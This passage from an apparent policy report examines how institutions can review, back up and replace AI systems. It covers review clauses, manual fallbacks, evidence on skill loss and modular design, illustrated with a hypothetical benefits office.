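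The weak point is the word "significant", because an agency can avoid a review by deciding that a rule's impact is too small. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's report found that agencies were carrying out relatively few of these reviews, partly because they had so much discretion over which rules qualified. In 1998 GAO recommended that agencies' public notices of section 610 reviews meet the law's requirements. Some agencies replied that they read the law differently, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. But another critical report, GAO (2007), led the government's small-business advocates to write guidance on the timing, scope and purpose of reviews.

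That guidance does not seem to have fixed section 610. The American Action Forum's *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews* describes the section as largely ineffective after more than 40 years, and blames vague definitions, narrow coverage and the lack of consequences for agencies that skip reviews. The Forum is a think tank that favours lighter regulation, but its diagnosis is close to that of the congressional researchers. Even a completion rate would mean little, because agencies decide how many reviews they must do.

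A clause can also leave it unclear who has to start the review. In 2019 Canada passed a law that gave its intelligence agencies new powers and required Parliament to review the law within four years. Global News' *Liberals blow past deadline to review major national security law* (2026) reports that the review hadn't happened three years after the deadline. The head of the agencies' watchdog had raised the delay with the public safety minister in November 2025. The minister's office later replied that starting the review was up to Parliament, and the chair of the committee most likely to conduct it did not respond to the reporters. Opposition from the agencies is unlikely to explain the delay, since Canada's main intelligence service had been pressing for years for a review of its own governing law.

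### Data nobody collected

A reviewer who arrives five years after a rule began can't go back and measure what things were like before. In the European audit, 73 of 102 laws required member states to supply monitoring information, and nine of the 34 newer laws had no such requirement. The auditors checked 80 completed reviews for data problems, and two-thirds of them acknowledged some. The evaluation of the EU's law on environmental noise, for example, had no baseline because nobody had done an impact assessment beforehand. The evaluators instead used the first noise maps that countries had drawn up under the law, so their comparison started after the law was already in force. The auditors praised them for being open about this.

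The United Kingdom has the same problem. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which Gibson chairs, is an independent body that checks the government's analysis of regulations. Its *Is regulation working as intended?* (2021) reported that more than one in five of the impact assessments the committee had examined had weak or very weak plans for monitoring and evaluation.

For an AI system, the missing data may be the data that would reveal the flaw. The invented benefits office kept no record of the people it wrongly turned away. A reviewer with only the office's files would find many prevented overpayments and very few mistakes, and would probably recommend keeping the model.

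Gibson and Kenche point out another difficulty, which arises even with good data. Removing a rule does not have the same effects as never having introduced it, because people and firms have already paid to adapt and may have to pay again to change back. A review could show that the benefits office was wrong to buy its scoring model without showing that the office should now drop the model. To decide that, the reviewer also has to estimate the cost of reversal, which few review clauses require.

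### Late reviews

Of the 85 reviews that the European auditors could compare with their legal deadlines, 69 (81%) were late. The average delay was just over a year across the whole sample and more than 16 months for the most thorough reviews, which were evaluations and "fitness checks" (reviews of a whole policy area). The Commission rarely explained a delay to Parliament or the Council. Some delays had decent reasons, since member states were slow to apply the laws or report on them, and some reviews went deeper than the law required.

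A late review is more expensive when an institution is losing its alternatives. In the invented benefits office, the cost of replacing the model rises by 3 million a year. If a review arrives 16 months late, replacing the model costs 4 million more, on top of the harm the model does in the meantime.

Since 2015, when British ministers use secondary legislation (detailed rules made under powers in an Act of Parliament) to regulate businesses or voluntary bodies, they have had to either include a review clause or publish a statement explaining why a review would be inappropriate. Reviews are usually due within five years of the rule taking effect. Departments completed 72% of these post-implementation reviews on time between 2016 and 2018, but under 40% in the following two years, partly because of the pandemic.

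Missing the deadline has no direct penalty. Someone could in principle take the department to court, but Gibson and Kenche doubt that many people have both the money and the motive. Ministers and officials build their reputations on new policies, and a review of an old one may expose a colleague's mistake. Departments also tend to put reviews off because, though important, they are never urgent.

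In April 2025 the Regulatory Policy Committee publicly named the departments responsible for 85 overdue reviews (*RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation*, 2025). It also wrote to the most senior official in each of the eight departments with the largest backlogs and published their promises to catch up. By December the number of overdue reviews had fallen to 47 (Regulatory Policy Committee, *Post-implementation reviews*, 2025).

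| Overdue reviews | April 2025 | December 2025 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All departments | 85 | 47 | 47 | 40 |
| Transport | 36 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Environment | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Housing | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The timing suggests that the list and the letters worked, at least on some departments. Transport cut its backlog by 27 and environment by nine, together 36 of the total fall of 38. But environment had started earlier. The National Audit Office had found 63 overdue reviews there in 2023, and the minister had admitted to Parliament that this was unacceptable. Scrutiny by auditors and Parliament may therefore cut backlogs as much as a league table does.

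The improvement then stopped because new reviews were becoming overdue about as fast as departments finished old ones, which kept the total at 47 (Regulatory Policy Committee, *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews*, 2026). *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* (Gibson, 2026) reports the same pattern at the transport department over the next six months. The department completed seven of its nine overdue reviews, but another four passed their deadlines, even though departments get a reminder a year ahead. The housing department had promised to clear its backlog by November 2026 and still had six reviews outstanding, although it expected to finish five of them that month. Publicity seems to help departments clear a backlog more than it helps them finish reviews on time.

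The official list behind the May figure, *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2026* (2026), warns that its data are not definitive. The May figure is a count of overdue reviews, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier percentages, which depend on how many reviews fell due.

Australia does better, completing close to 100% of the reviews it requires. It requires far fewer, mainly for rules with a substantial or widespread effect on the economy and for rules that went ahead without an adequate impact assessment. The Office of Impact Analysis' *2025-26 Post Implementation Review* page separately lists the reviews that departments still have to complete and those they have finished. The prime minister also chases ministers who fall behind, which probably carries more weight than a letter from an advisory committee. Gibson and Kenche credit the public lists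 and the prime minister's reminders together, but concede that there is little information on how much the lists contribute by themselves.

### Reviews that change nothing

Of 88 completed European reviews, 79 clearly indicated an outcome or next steps. The Commission sent its reports to Parliament and the Council, and the auditors searched agendas and minutes for a response. Within six months of publication, Parliament had reacted to 17 of 77 reports (22%) and the Council to 27 (35%). These figures probably understate the reports' influence, since lawmakers may use a report years later when they amend the law. However, the Commission was supposed to draw up its follow-up plans within those six months.

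The audit's most striking case concerns car emissions. In a November 2013 fitness check of the rules for approving new vehicles for sale, the Commission acknowledged that the official test might not fully represent real driving, so that cars on the road emitted more than the legal limits and made EU air-quality targets harder to meet. Two months later, its impact assessment for a proposal to reduce pollution from road vehicles did not take up the fitness check's findings, including the problem with the test. The "Dieselgate" scandal broke in September 2015, when American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official tests and cut emissions during them.

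The fitness check had not revealed the cheating, and even a prompt response could hardly have put a new test into use by 2015. The second document must also have been well advanced when the first came out. Still, the Commission had published evidence that its main measure of emissions was unreliable, then left that evidence out of its next analysis of the same subject. An institution that judges an AI system by a test score could easily ignore its own evidence that the score is unreliable.

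The Commission's remedy is the "evaluate first" principle, under which officials evaluate an existing law before they propose changes to it. In six of the 29 impact assessments in the audit, officials had not followed it, for no apparent reason. The Commission's own scrutiny board put compliance at 50% in 2016 and 75% in 2017, and Gibson and Kenche give later figures of 72% for 2021 and almost 90% for 2022. Compliance has risen, but the figures overstate the improvement, because officials can comply by writing the evaluation and the new proposal's impact assessment together. In 2022 there were 70 impact assessments and only eight standalone evaluations. The auditors had already warned that an evaluation done this way may be less independent and may come too late to be useful.

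A review can come too late to inform a decision, as happened with Britain's 5p charge for plastic bags. In February 2021 the government decided to double the charge to 10p and extend it to small shops, but it didn't complete its review of the 5p charge until three months later. The Regulatory Policy Committee rated that review "not fit for purpose".

According to the committee's 2021 account, British reviews very rarely lead to changes in the rules, even when departments do them properly. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *From review to reform* (2026) describes many cases in which a department's own review recommended a change, with good evidence, and nothing followed, so sound rules are probably not the only reason. The committee doesn't count these cases, so we don't know how often British departments act on their reviews. The league table doesn't show this either, because a department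 can clear its backlog by publishing reviews that nobody acts on.

American bank regulators face a similar criticism. A federal law requires them to review their rules at least every ten years and report to Congress, and as of July 2026 they were conducting their third such review, according to GAO (2026). ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2026) reports the auditors' finding that the agencies had no documented procedure for identifying outdated rules or for deciding whether a problem called for action. The auditors also found that the outcomes of past reviews were often hard to identify, and that it was unclear whether later rule changes were connected to the reviews. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had already called the past reviews "underwhelming", as ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2025) reports. She complained that they had not reduced the burden on banks,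 which is only one possible purpose of a review.

### Review duties in laws on AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and since amended, contains a review clause, Article 112. The Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether to add new high-risk areas and whether the system of supervision needs strengthening. Its first report on the Act as a whole is due by 2 August 2029.

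The Act's review clause is clearer than many of the clauses in the 2018 audit. It names the reviewer, sets dates, lists topics and requires national authorities to give the Commission the information it requests. But the Commission proposed the Act and helps to enforce it, so it will partly be judging its own work. It has to propose amendments only "if necessary", and the clause does not oblige Parliament or the Council to answer the Commission's reports. If the 2028 report ran as late as the average evaluation in the audit, it would appear in December 2029.

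In May 2026 Colorado adopted a broader duty when Governor Jared Polis signed a law requiring state agencies to review their rules every five years (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The same day, he signed an AI law that, among other things, requires that people be told when AI is used in important decisions about jobs, housing or health care. The review law is too new to have a record. Polis presented it as a way to lower the cost of doing business, and British ministers value their reviews for much the same reason. An agency that considers only what a rule costs businesses might recommend dropping the notice requirement, because its benefits go to job applicants and tenants.

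The review duties in Colorado and Britain may not cover the benefits office's scoring model, because they apply to rules and an office can buy a model under an ordinary contract. The British duty is narrower than Colorado's, covering the regulation of businesses and voluntary bodies but not how a department treats its own claimants. An institution that wants its AI system reviewed will probably have to write a review clause into the contract or into the rule that lets staff act on the system's output.

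### What a usable clause specifies

A review clause for the benefits office should begin with a question specific enough to answer. An instruction to "review the operation of the model" would allow almost any report. A better clause would require reviewers to report what share of refused claims were valid, what share of paid claims were not, and what it would now cost to stop using the model. The cost of stopping matters because it changes every year.

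The clause should then say what data the office must collect from the first day. For example, caseworkers who can't see the model's scores could review 400 randomly chosen refused claims each year and decide them again. If 10% of refusals were wrong, a sample of that size would usually give an estimate within about three percentage points of the truth. The office would need to keep enough people who can decide claims by hand, and it would have some extra costs even if the model turned out to be sound.

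The reviewer should not be the team that bought the model. Departments usually review their own rules, so they have a reason to avoid awkward evidence, although an outside reviewer would still depend on them for data. A common compromise is to have the department write the review and an independent body check it. The UK's law on subsidies to businesses goes further and assigns the review to a unit of the competition authority. Mondaq's *UK Subsidy Control* (2026) describes the unit's first report, which came out on 25 June 2026 and made three main recommendations. The responsible department has since published a response with goals for the next six to twelve months. The unit wasn't fully independent either, because it also advises on large subsidies and so had to assess its own work.

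The right deadline depends on how quickly evidence builds up. The Commission's guidance calls for at least three full years of data before an evaluation, which makes sense for a law that 27 countries have to put into practice. An office that scores thousands of claims a month could learn a lot in one year, before its model and staffing have changed too much. But Gibson and Kenche warn that a premature review can be worse than none, because it uses up resources and forestalls a better one later. They also suggest specifying in advance which events, such as a change in technology, should bring a review forward. A major update to the model would be an obvious choice.

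The clause should also set a starting date. In *Reviewing reviews*, Paxton and Rutter (2025) studied the independent policy reviews that British ministers commission. They advise allowing at least six months for most reviews, but warn that reviews that take too long can lose political momentum. If the office's contract renews every January, the review might start in March and finish in September, leaving three months to act on it. A report that arrived in February would have the same problem as the review of the bag charge.

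Finally, the clause must require someone to respond to the review. The Regulatory Policy Committee wants every recommendation for change to come with an action plan, a timetable, a named official or team who owns it, and a way of tracking progress. The clause could also require the head of the office to publish reasons for rejecting a recommendation, so that any rejection is at least a deliberate decision.

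None of this compels anyone to act, but a clause can add a consequence for failing to do so. From 2010 the UK's coalition government paired a review, usually within five years, with expiry within seven, so a department that wanted to keep a rule had to review it first. Gibson and Kenche note that a popular rule might still win an extension without a review. For the benefits office, a milder penalty might be easier to enforce. If the review or the response were late, the contract could be renewed for at most three months at a time, and staff could not withhold money based on a score until both had been published.

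## Manual fallbacks

To bar staff from acting on a score until a review appears, the benefits office needs a manual fallback that lets them decide claims without the score. Most of the difficulty is in maintaining it.

The office's fallback would need five things. Caseworkers must know how to decide a claim from start to finish. They need claimants' current records in a form they can read while the supplier's software is off, and a written procedure that matches this year's rules. Someone on duty must have the authority to switch over without first asking the supplier or the ministry. The office also needs a tested way to switch back, because its main records will be wrong until staff have entered the decisions they made by hand. The fallback can fail if any one of these is missing, since even expert caseworkers can do little for a claimant whose file they cannot open.

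Someone who only confirms or rejects a system's recommendations is not a manual fallback, though she is easy to mistake for one. When the system is off, she has nothing to approve. Approving recommendations may also not teach her to do the job herself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who hand tasks to AI agents may never acquire the expertise they would need to take over when the automation fails.

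A backup copy of the model protects the office if a server fails, but not if the model is flawed. The supplier trained both copies on the same old cases, so both will turn away the same people. Restoring last year's version helps only if that version predates the flaw. A rival supplier's model might not share the flaw, but switching to it also takes preparation.

### How a fallback becomes a document

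Suppose the office now receives 10,000 claims a week, and a caseworker can decide 40 a week by hand. Deciding all the claims would take 250 caseworkers. The office has 60 left, who could decide 2,400, so 7,600 claims would go undecided each week. A six-week outage would leave a backlog of 45,600.

The departure of forty caseworkers explains only part of the backlog. When the office bought the model, it had 100 caseworkers and about 4,000 claims a week. It has since taken over two neighbouring regions without hiring anyone, because the model could handle the extra claims. If all 100 caseworkers had stayed, the backlog would still be 36,000 claims. An office can therefore lose most of its manual fallback without cutting any jobs, if its workload outgrows its staff.

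The fallback also shrinks while the number of staff stays the same. If 15% of the sixty caseworkers leave each year, and their replacements have only ever worked with the score, then after five years about 27 of the sixty will have decided claims without it. The written plan would still list sixty caseworkers and would pass any audit that only checked whether a plan existed.

Recruitment is too slow to help in an outage if a new caseworker needs three months' training, and it also requires someone to train them. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that people learn such skills through guided practice, so an organisation that replaces its experienced staff with AI also loses its teachers. *AI Debris* (2026) calls the result "capability debris" and warns that managers often expect the old abilities to return once they remove the AI system. Both papers argue from concepts and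 earlier research, and neither measures how long such abilities take to rebuild.

Returning to the main system takes work too. In six weeks, sixty caseworkers would decide 14,400 claims on paper. If each claim took ten minutes to enter into the main system, the backlog would take 2,400 hours, or a full week's work for all sixty caseworkers.

### Whether people lose the skill

The caseworkers who stay may also get worse at the job, a problem Lisanne Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). As *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) summarises her argument, the more reliable a system is, the less able its operators are to step in when it fails. Operators of a reliable system get little practice at the work they would have to take over.

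The best-established evidence comes from aviation. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, pilots who rely on automation largely keep their hand-flying skills but lose more of the mental skills, such as keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. This is discouraging for a benefits office, where nearly all the work is mental.

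The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021. After that, whether the tool was on or off depended on the date of the examination. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for nearly 28 years on average.

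Before they had the AI tool, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the tool was off, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Critics have raised serious objections to the study. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might only have changed their habits. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists other complaints, including that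 the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking and that its secondary measures did not fall significantly.

The complaint about secondary measures is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about a fifth. That is similar to the main result, and the study may have been too small to confirm it. But the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). If the doctors did get worse, it may have been mainly at finding the less dangerous growths.

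A later Norwegian trial tested for the same effect and did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using an AI tool. It measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

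| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the tool, but after it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Norwegian results are therefore compatible with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish study's central estimate of 0.69.

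The two studies measured different things, though. The Norwegian trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline that affected only those. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Habit could also explain the difference, because the Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had a stretch without it to readjust. Neither study tested this, but it matters for a fallback because staff can probably break a habit faster than they can relearn a skill.

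Other evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, reported better results among those who had trained with AI. It is reasonable to expect some skill loss over several years, but there is too little evidence to assume that it is fast or inevitable.

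In the benefits office, losing staff matters more than losing skill. The departure of forty caseworkers added 9,600 claims to the six-week backlog. If the sixty who remain had become a fifth slower, the backlog would grow by another 2,880.

### Ireland's return to pen and paper

Early on 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted much of the computer system at Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides the country's public health services and has 54 acute hospitals. The HSE shut down all its IT systems that day to contain the attack. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review for the HSE's board, describes what followed.

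Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, medical imaging, email and networked phones. Many went back to pen and paper and kept in touch by mobile phone, by fax and in person. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres. According to The Stack, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services.

The HSE had restored about half of its applications after a month, and 1,075 of 1,087 by 21 September. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) gives the time to restore service as 130 days, against an average of 70 for such attacks. Recovery could have taken much longer if the attackers had not released a decryption key after six days. PwC thought that without the key the HSE would probably have lost some data permanently, because it copied its backups to offline tape only periodically.

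Two of the five parts of a fallback worked well. The HSE had the authority to switch off its systems and used it within hours. It also had people with the necessary skills, because its doctors and nurses still treated patients every day and used their own judgement rather than a machine's. PwC credits their improvised workarounds with keeping a basic service going.

The records were a much bigger problem. Primary care staff could not see their appointment lists, patients' contact details or treatment histories, so they could not even ring people to cancel. The HSE had no plan for losing all its systems and no list of which ones to restore first. Staff had also given many patients temporary record numbers, and they were still matching those to the patients' permanent records when PwC reported in December, nearly seven months after the attack.

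PwC concluded that the units best able to keep going were arguably those that still relied on paper. It took this as a sign of how much the health service needed to modernise. That is fair, since paper records are slower and harder to share in everyday use. A printed or offline copy of essential information, refreshed every night, would preserve some of paper's resilience without giving up the computers.

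The Irish case can't show whether drills for such an outage work, because the HSE had never planned for one. Its emergency plans covered bad weather, pandemics, serious accidents and terrorism, and assumed that critical infrastructure would stay available. PwC found that COVID-19 and earlier IT disruptions had made the HSE better at managing a crisis, but that experience couldn't make up for the lack of printed patient lists.

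Clinicians at Ireland's HSE lost their information but kept their expertise. If an office loses an AI system, caseworkers who have relied on its score for years might have lost some of both.

### Drills and legal duties

Airline pilots have to use simulators to rehearse failures that most of them will never meet in flight. The benefits office could do something similar by switching off the model for one district for a week each year and counting the claims staff decide correctly. If they managed 25 each instead of the planned 40, the office should expect a six-week outage to leave 51,000 undecided claims, not 45,600. The drill should include some cases where staff have to work out what is wrong themselves, because the aviation research suggests that this ability fades first. It should end only when staff have entered their decisions into the main system.

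American rules and guidance cover emergency operations and recovery for hospitals, electricity companies and banks. But Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that none of them requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. A hospital could probably comply by planning to restore its AI system quickly, but that plan would not help if the AI system itself were the problem.

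Laws written for AI add little. Perez examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement for a way to stop a system or service. That proportion slightly understates how much the law requires, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots and another twelve are international instruments, technical standards or company commitments, most of which have no legal force. Without those two groups, the count is seven out of fifteen.

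A bigger concern is that only three of the seven, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four provide for measures such as suspending a service or revoking a licence to use it. None of the forty fully explains how the people involved should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, and when they may restart the system.

A fallback handles the work that remains after a system is stopped under these provisions. The EU's AI Act comes close to addressing this when it says that developers "may" make high-risk systems robust through redundancy, which "may" include backup plans. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would have the homeland security secretary consider requiring operators to be able to switch to a backup system or an earlier version. Under either measure, an office's backup could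 have the same flaw as the system it replaces.

An institution can lose a model for reasons unrelated to its own systems. In June 2026 an American export-control directive led Anthropic, an AI developer, to withdraw two of its models.

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a duty to keep essential services running when an AI system stops. Each sector's rules would set the minimum level of service, such as enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records and test that they could restore them. The regulator would also need its own plan, so that it could act without the systems it might order others to stop.

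Perez also suggests delaying some actions so that a person can intervene before they become irreversible. In the benefits office, a decision to stop someone's payments might take effect only after ten days. If staff discovered a fault, they could cancel the past ten days' decisions before anyone missed a payment. The delay would cost the office some money in overpayments. Perez would limit delays to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait.

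A duty to maintain a minimum service seems right for hospitals and benefits offices, where people can come to serious harm within days. But the duty would need a practical test, because if inspectors asked only for a plan, many institutions would write one and do nothing more.

### Paying for idle capacity

The obvious objection to a manual fallback is that it means paying people to wait for something that may never happen. The objection holds for a full fallback at the benefits office, which, given its figures, should not keep 250 caseworkers just in case. It would need another 190, who would cost 9.5 million a year at 50,000 each. In the earlier test, the chance of a flaw was 0.3 and the avoidable loss was 20 million, so even a fallback that made reversal free and certain would be worth only 6 million in total.

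Having the existing sixty practice deciding claims without seeing the score is much cheaper. If each did this one day a week, the office would lose at most a fifth of their time, worth 600,000 a year. The true cost would be lower because they would still decide about 480 claims a week on those days.

Cheaper reversal alone might not justify spending even 600,000 on practising decisions without the model. If there is a 0.3 chance of a flaw and the office is certain to act on it, the spending pays off only if it lowers the cost of reversal by at least 2 million. In the earlier example that cost rises by 3 million a year, partly because other procedures come to depend on the score, and practice doesn't prevent that. But practice would also help in an ordinary outage, and comparing the practice decisions with the model's would give the office much of the evidence that a good review needs. It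 would also strengthen the office's position when the supplier's contract is renewed.

Practising without AI can also harm the public. *Managing the Human Fallback* points out that when a worker performs worse than the AI system, keeping them involved builds their skill but lowers the quality of the output. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about eight percentage points. If that is right, a hospital that makes its doctors practise without AI will miss some adenomas it would have found with AI. Pedersen and colleagues note that more recent studies of everyday clinical practice have cast doubt on the benefit, so the harm may be smaller.

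An office that works on paper can avoid most of this. A caseworker could decide the claim before looking at the AI score, then ask a colleague to check the file if the score differed from the decision. The claimant would benefit from both the caseworker's judgment and the score, while the caseworker kept practicing how to decide claims without it.

### Fallbacks for part of the work

A fallback that covers only urgent cases needs fewer staff. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 weekly claims come from people who can't pay for food or rent. Deciding those takes 38 of the office's sixty caseworkers, but someone first has to identify the urgent claims. At five minutes per claim, sorting all 10,000 would occupy about 21 caseworkers full-time. The other 39 could decide about 1,560 claims a week, just enough to cover the urgent ones.

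| Approach | Caseworkers | Claims decided each week | Undecided after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fallback | 250 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Remaining staff, claims in order of arrival | 60 | 2,400 | 45,600 |
| Remaining staff, urgent claims first | 60 | about 1,560 | about 50,600 |

Putting urgent claims first adds about 5,000 to the backlog, but it protects the people who would suffer most from waiting. Without it, the office would reach only about a quarter of the urgent claims each week. Asking on the claim form whether the applicant has money for the next two weeks would cut the sorting time, although some people would exaggerate.

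The office also needs a rule for everyone else. If the law allowed it, the office could pay them a provisional amount and check their claims later. That would help honest claimants but could also attract criminal rings like those in Michigan in 2020.

These arrangements are meant for outages of a few weeks and would not be enough during the replacement of a flawed model, which took Michigan years. At 7,600 undecided claims a week, the backlog would reach about 395,000 after a year. During a replacement, it makes more sense for staff to take over the work in which the model does the most harm. If the model flags 1,000 claims a week, 25 caseworkers could decide all of them from the files, without seeing the scores, while the system continued to pay the rest. The model's flags would still determine who has to wait, as they did in Michigan after staff took over the fraud findings.

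The people who keep this work going would also make the model easier to replace. Training and checking a new model requires past claims that someone has decided correctly. Suppose the office wants 5,000 of them, which is 125 weeks of work for one caseworker. If all 60 caseworkers can still decide claims by hand and each spends one day a week on the task, they will finish in about ten weeks, compared with 23 weeks if only 27 can.

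## Replaceable components

A new model trained on claims that caseworkers decided by hand is useful to the benefits office only if it fits into the rest of the system. Ideally, the scoring model would be a module connected to the other parts only through a fixed interface, so that replacing it would cost little more than buying another. AI models are rarely that separate from the work around them, although an office can do a lot to make them so.

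### Why separate parts are easier to change

Herbert Simon's essay "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962) illustrates the advantage of building from stable units with two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles a watch in one go, and it falls apart whenever a customer interrupts him. Hora builds stable units of about ten parts and joins them into larger ones, so he loses only the unit he is working on when he is interrupted. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time they add a part, Tempus takes thousands of times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

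Simon called systems like Hora's watches "nearly decomposable", meaning that parts affect one another strongly within a unit and weakly across units. Over a short period each unit behaves almost independently, but the weak effects add up over time. In the benefits office, a score that slightly changes which claims caseworkers see this month will change what they know over several years.

In "On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules" (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas worked out where to divide a program into modules by comparing two designs for a small indexing program. In the first, each module handled one step of the processing. In the second, each module contained a decision that might later change, such as how to store the text, and hid it from the rest of the program. Changing how the text was stored meant altering every module in the first design but only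 one in the second.

By this reasoning, an office should make whatever it expects to replace a separate component, and the model is an obvious candidate. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software company Verint has had to replace the language models behind its products roughly every 12 months as suppliers retire them.

### What splitting a system is worth

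Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark's *Design Rules* (2000) treats each module as an option, because its owner may replace it but doesn't have to.

Suppose the office commissions a new version of its entire system. The improvement over the old version follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of σ. Half the time the new version is worse, so the office keeps the old one and gains nothing. Otherwise the new version is better by about 0.8σ on average, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.8σ = 0.4σ.

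Now suppose the system consists of j independent modules that share the uncertainty equally. The variances of independent parts add up, so each module has a variance of σ²/j and a standard deviation of σ/√j. If the office tests each new module and keeps only the better ones, it gains 0.4σ/√j from each, and

expected gain = j × 0.4σ/√j = 0.4σ√j.

If σ is 10 million, replacing the system as a whole gains 4 million on average, and replacing it as four modules gains 8 million. The extra 4 million comes from being able to accept good modules without also accepting bad ones.

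More modules are not always better, because each one needs an interface and its own tests. If those cost 1 million per module, the net gain from j modules is 4√j − j million. It peaks at 4 million with four modules, then falls to about 3.6 million at seven and zero at sixteen.

The formula also assumes that the value of one module doesn't depend on the others. Suppose a new model and a new threshold would together gain the office 3 million, but either one alone would lose it 2 million. An office that tests them one at a time will reject both. If every part has to change at once, the expected gain goes back to 0.4σ, however many modules the system has.

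A milder problem is that the modules may tend to succeed or fail together, perhaps because one supplier built them all from the same data. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of modules and the same total uncertainty, four modules raise the expected gain by about 26% instead of doubling it. The office gets none of this gain if it can't tell a better module from a worse one.

### The benefits office, part by part

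In "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described how badly the independence assumption fits machine learning, using the slogan "changing anything changes everything". They warned that a manually set threshold might be wrong after a model update, and that other systems might be using a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Both warnings apply to the benefits office, though the paper predates today's language models.

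Suppose its scoring model is a language model that follows a written prompt and that the supplier fine-tuned (trained further) on the office's old cases.

| Part | How it depends on the present model | What makes it easier to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier decides when to update or retire it | A second model that has passed the office's tests |
| Prompts | Some wording corrects this model's particular mistakes | A note of what each instruction is for |
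| Fine-tuning data | The cases are reusable, but the training is not | The office's own copy of the cases, with known errors corrected |
| Decision thresholds | A score of 70 has a meaning only on this model's scale | A threshold based on error rates or staff capacity |
| Case records | Old scores sit among the facts, in the supplier's format | A common format, with scores in a separate file |
| Evaluation tests | They count the old model's answers as correct | Claims that caseworkers decided without seeing a score |
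| Staff procedures | Manuals, letters and targets mention the score | Wording that refers to the reasons for a decision |

Two models can share a programming interface and still not be interchangeable. The interface specifies that the office sends a claim and gets back a number from 0 to 100, but not what the number means. Suppose the old model gives 1,000 of the 10,000 weekly claims a score of 70 or more, and a new model ranks the claims in exactly the same order but gives 1,500 of them at least 70. Investigators would then have 500 more claims a week, enough work for 12 or 13 caseworkers.

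Moving the cut-off helps with that problem more for some models than for others. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions, found that a model could rank two cases correctly and still put both on the same side of the cut-off. Choosing a better cut-off raised accuracy on such pairs to 74.2% for one model but only 30.6% for another.

### What breaks when one model replaces another

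Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied open-source applications that relied on models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the changes away from a retired model came after the shutdown date, though not all of these applications had broken. In a manually checked sample, 40% of the genuine late changes were repairs and 45% were planned changes that mentioned no breakage.

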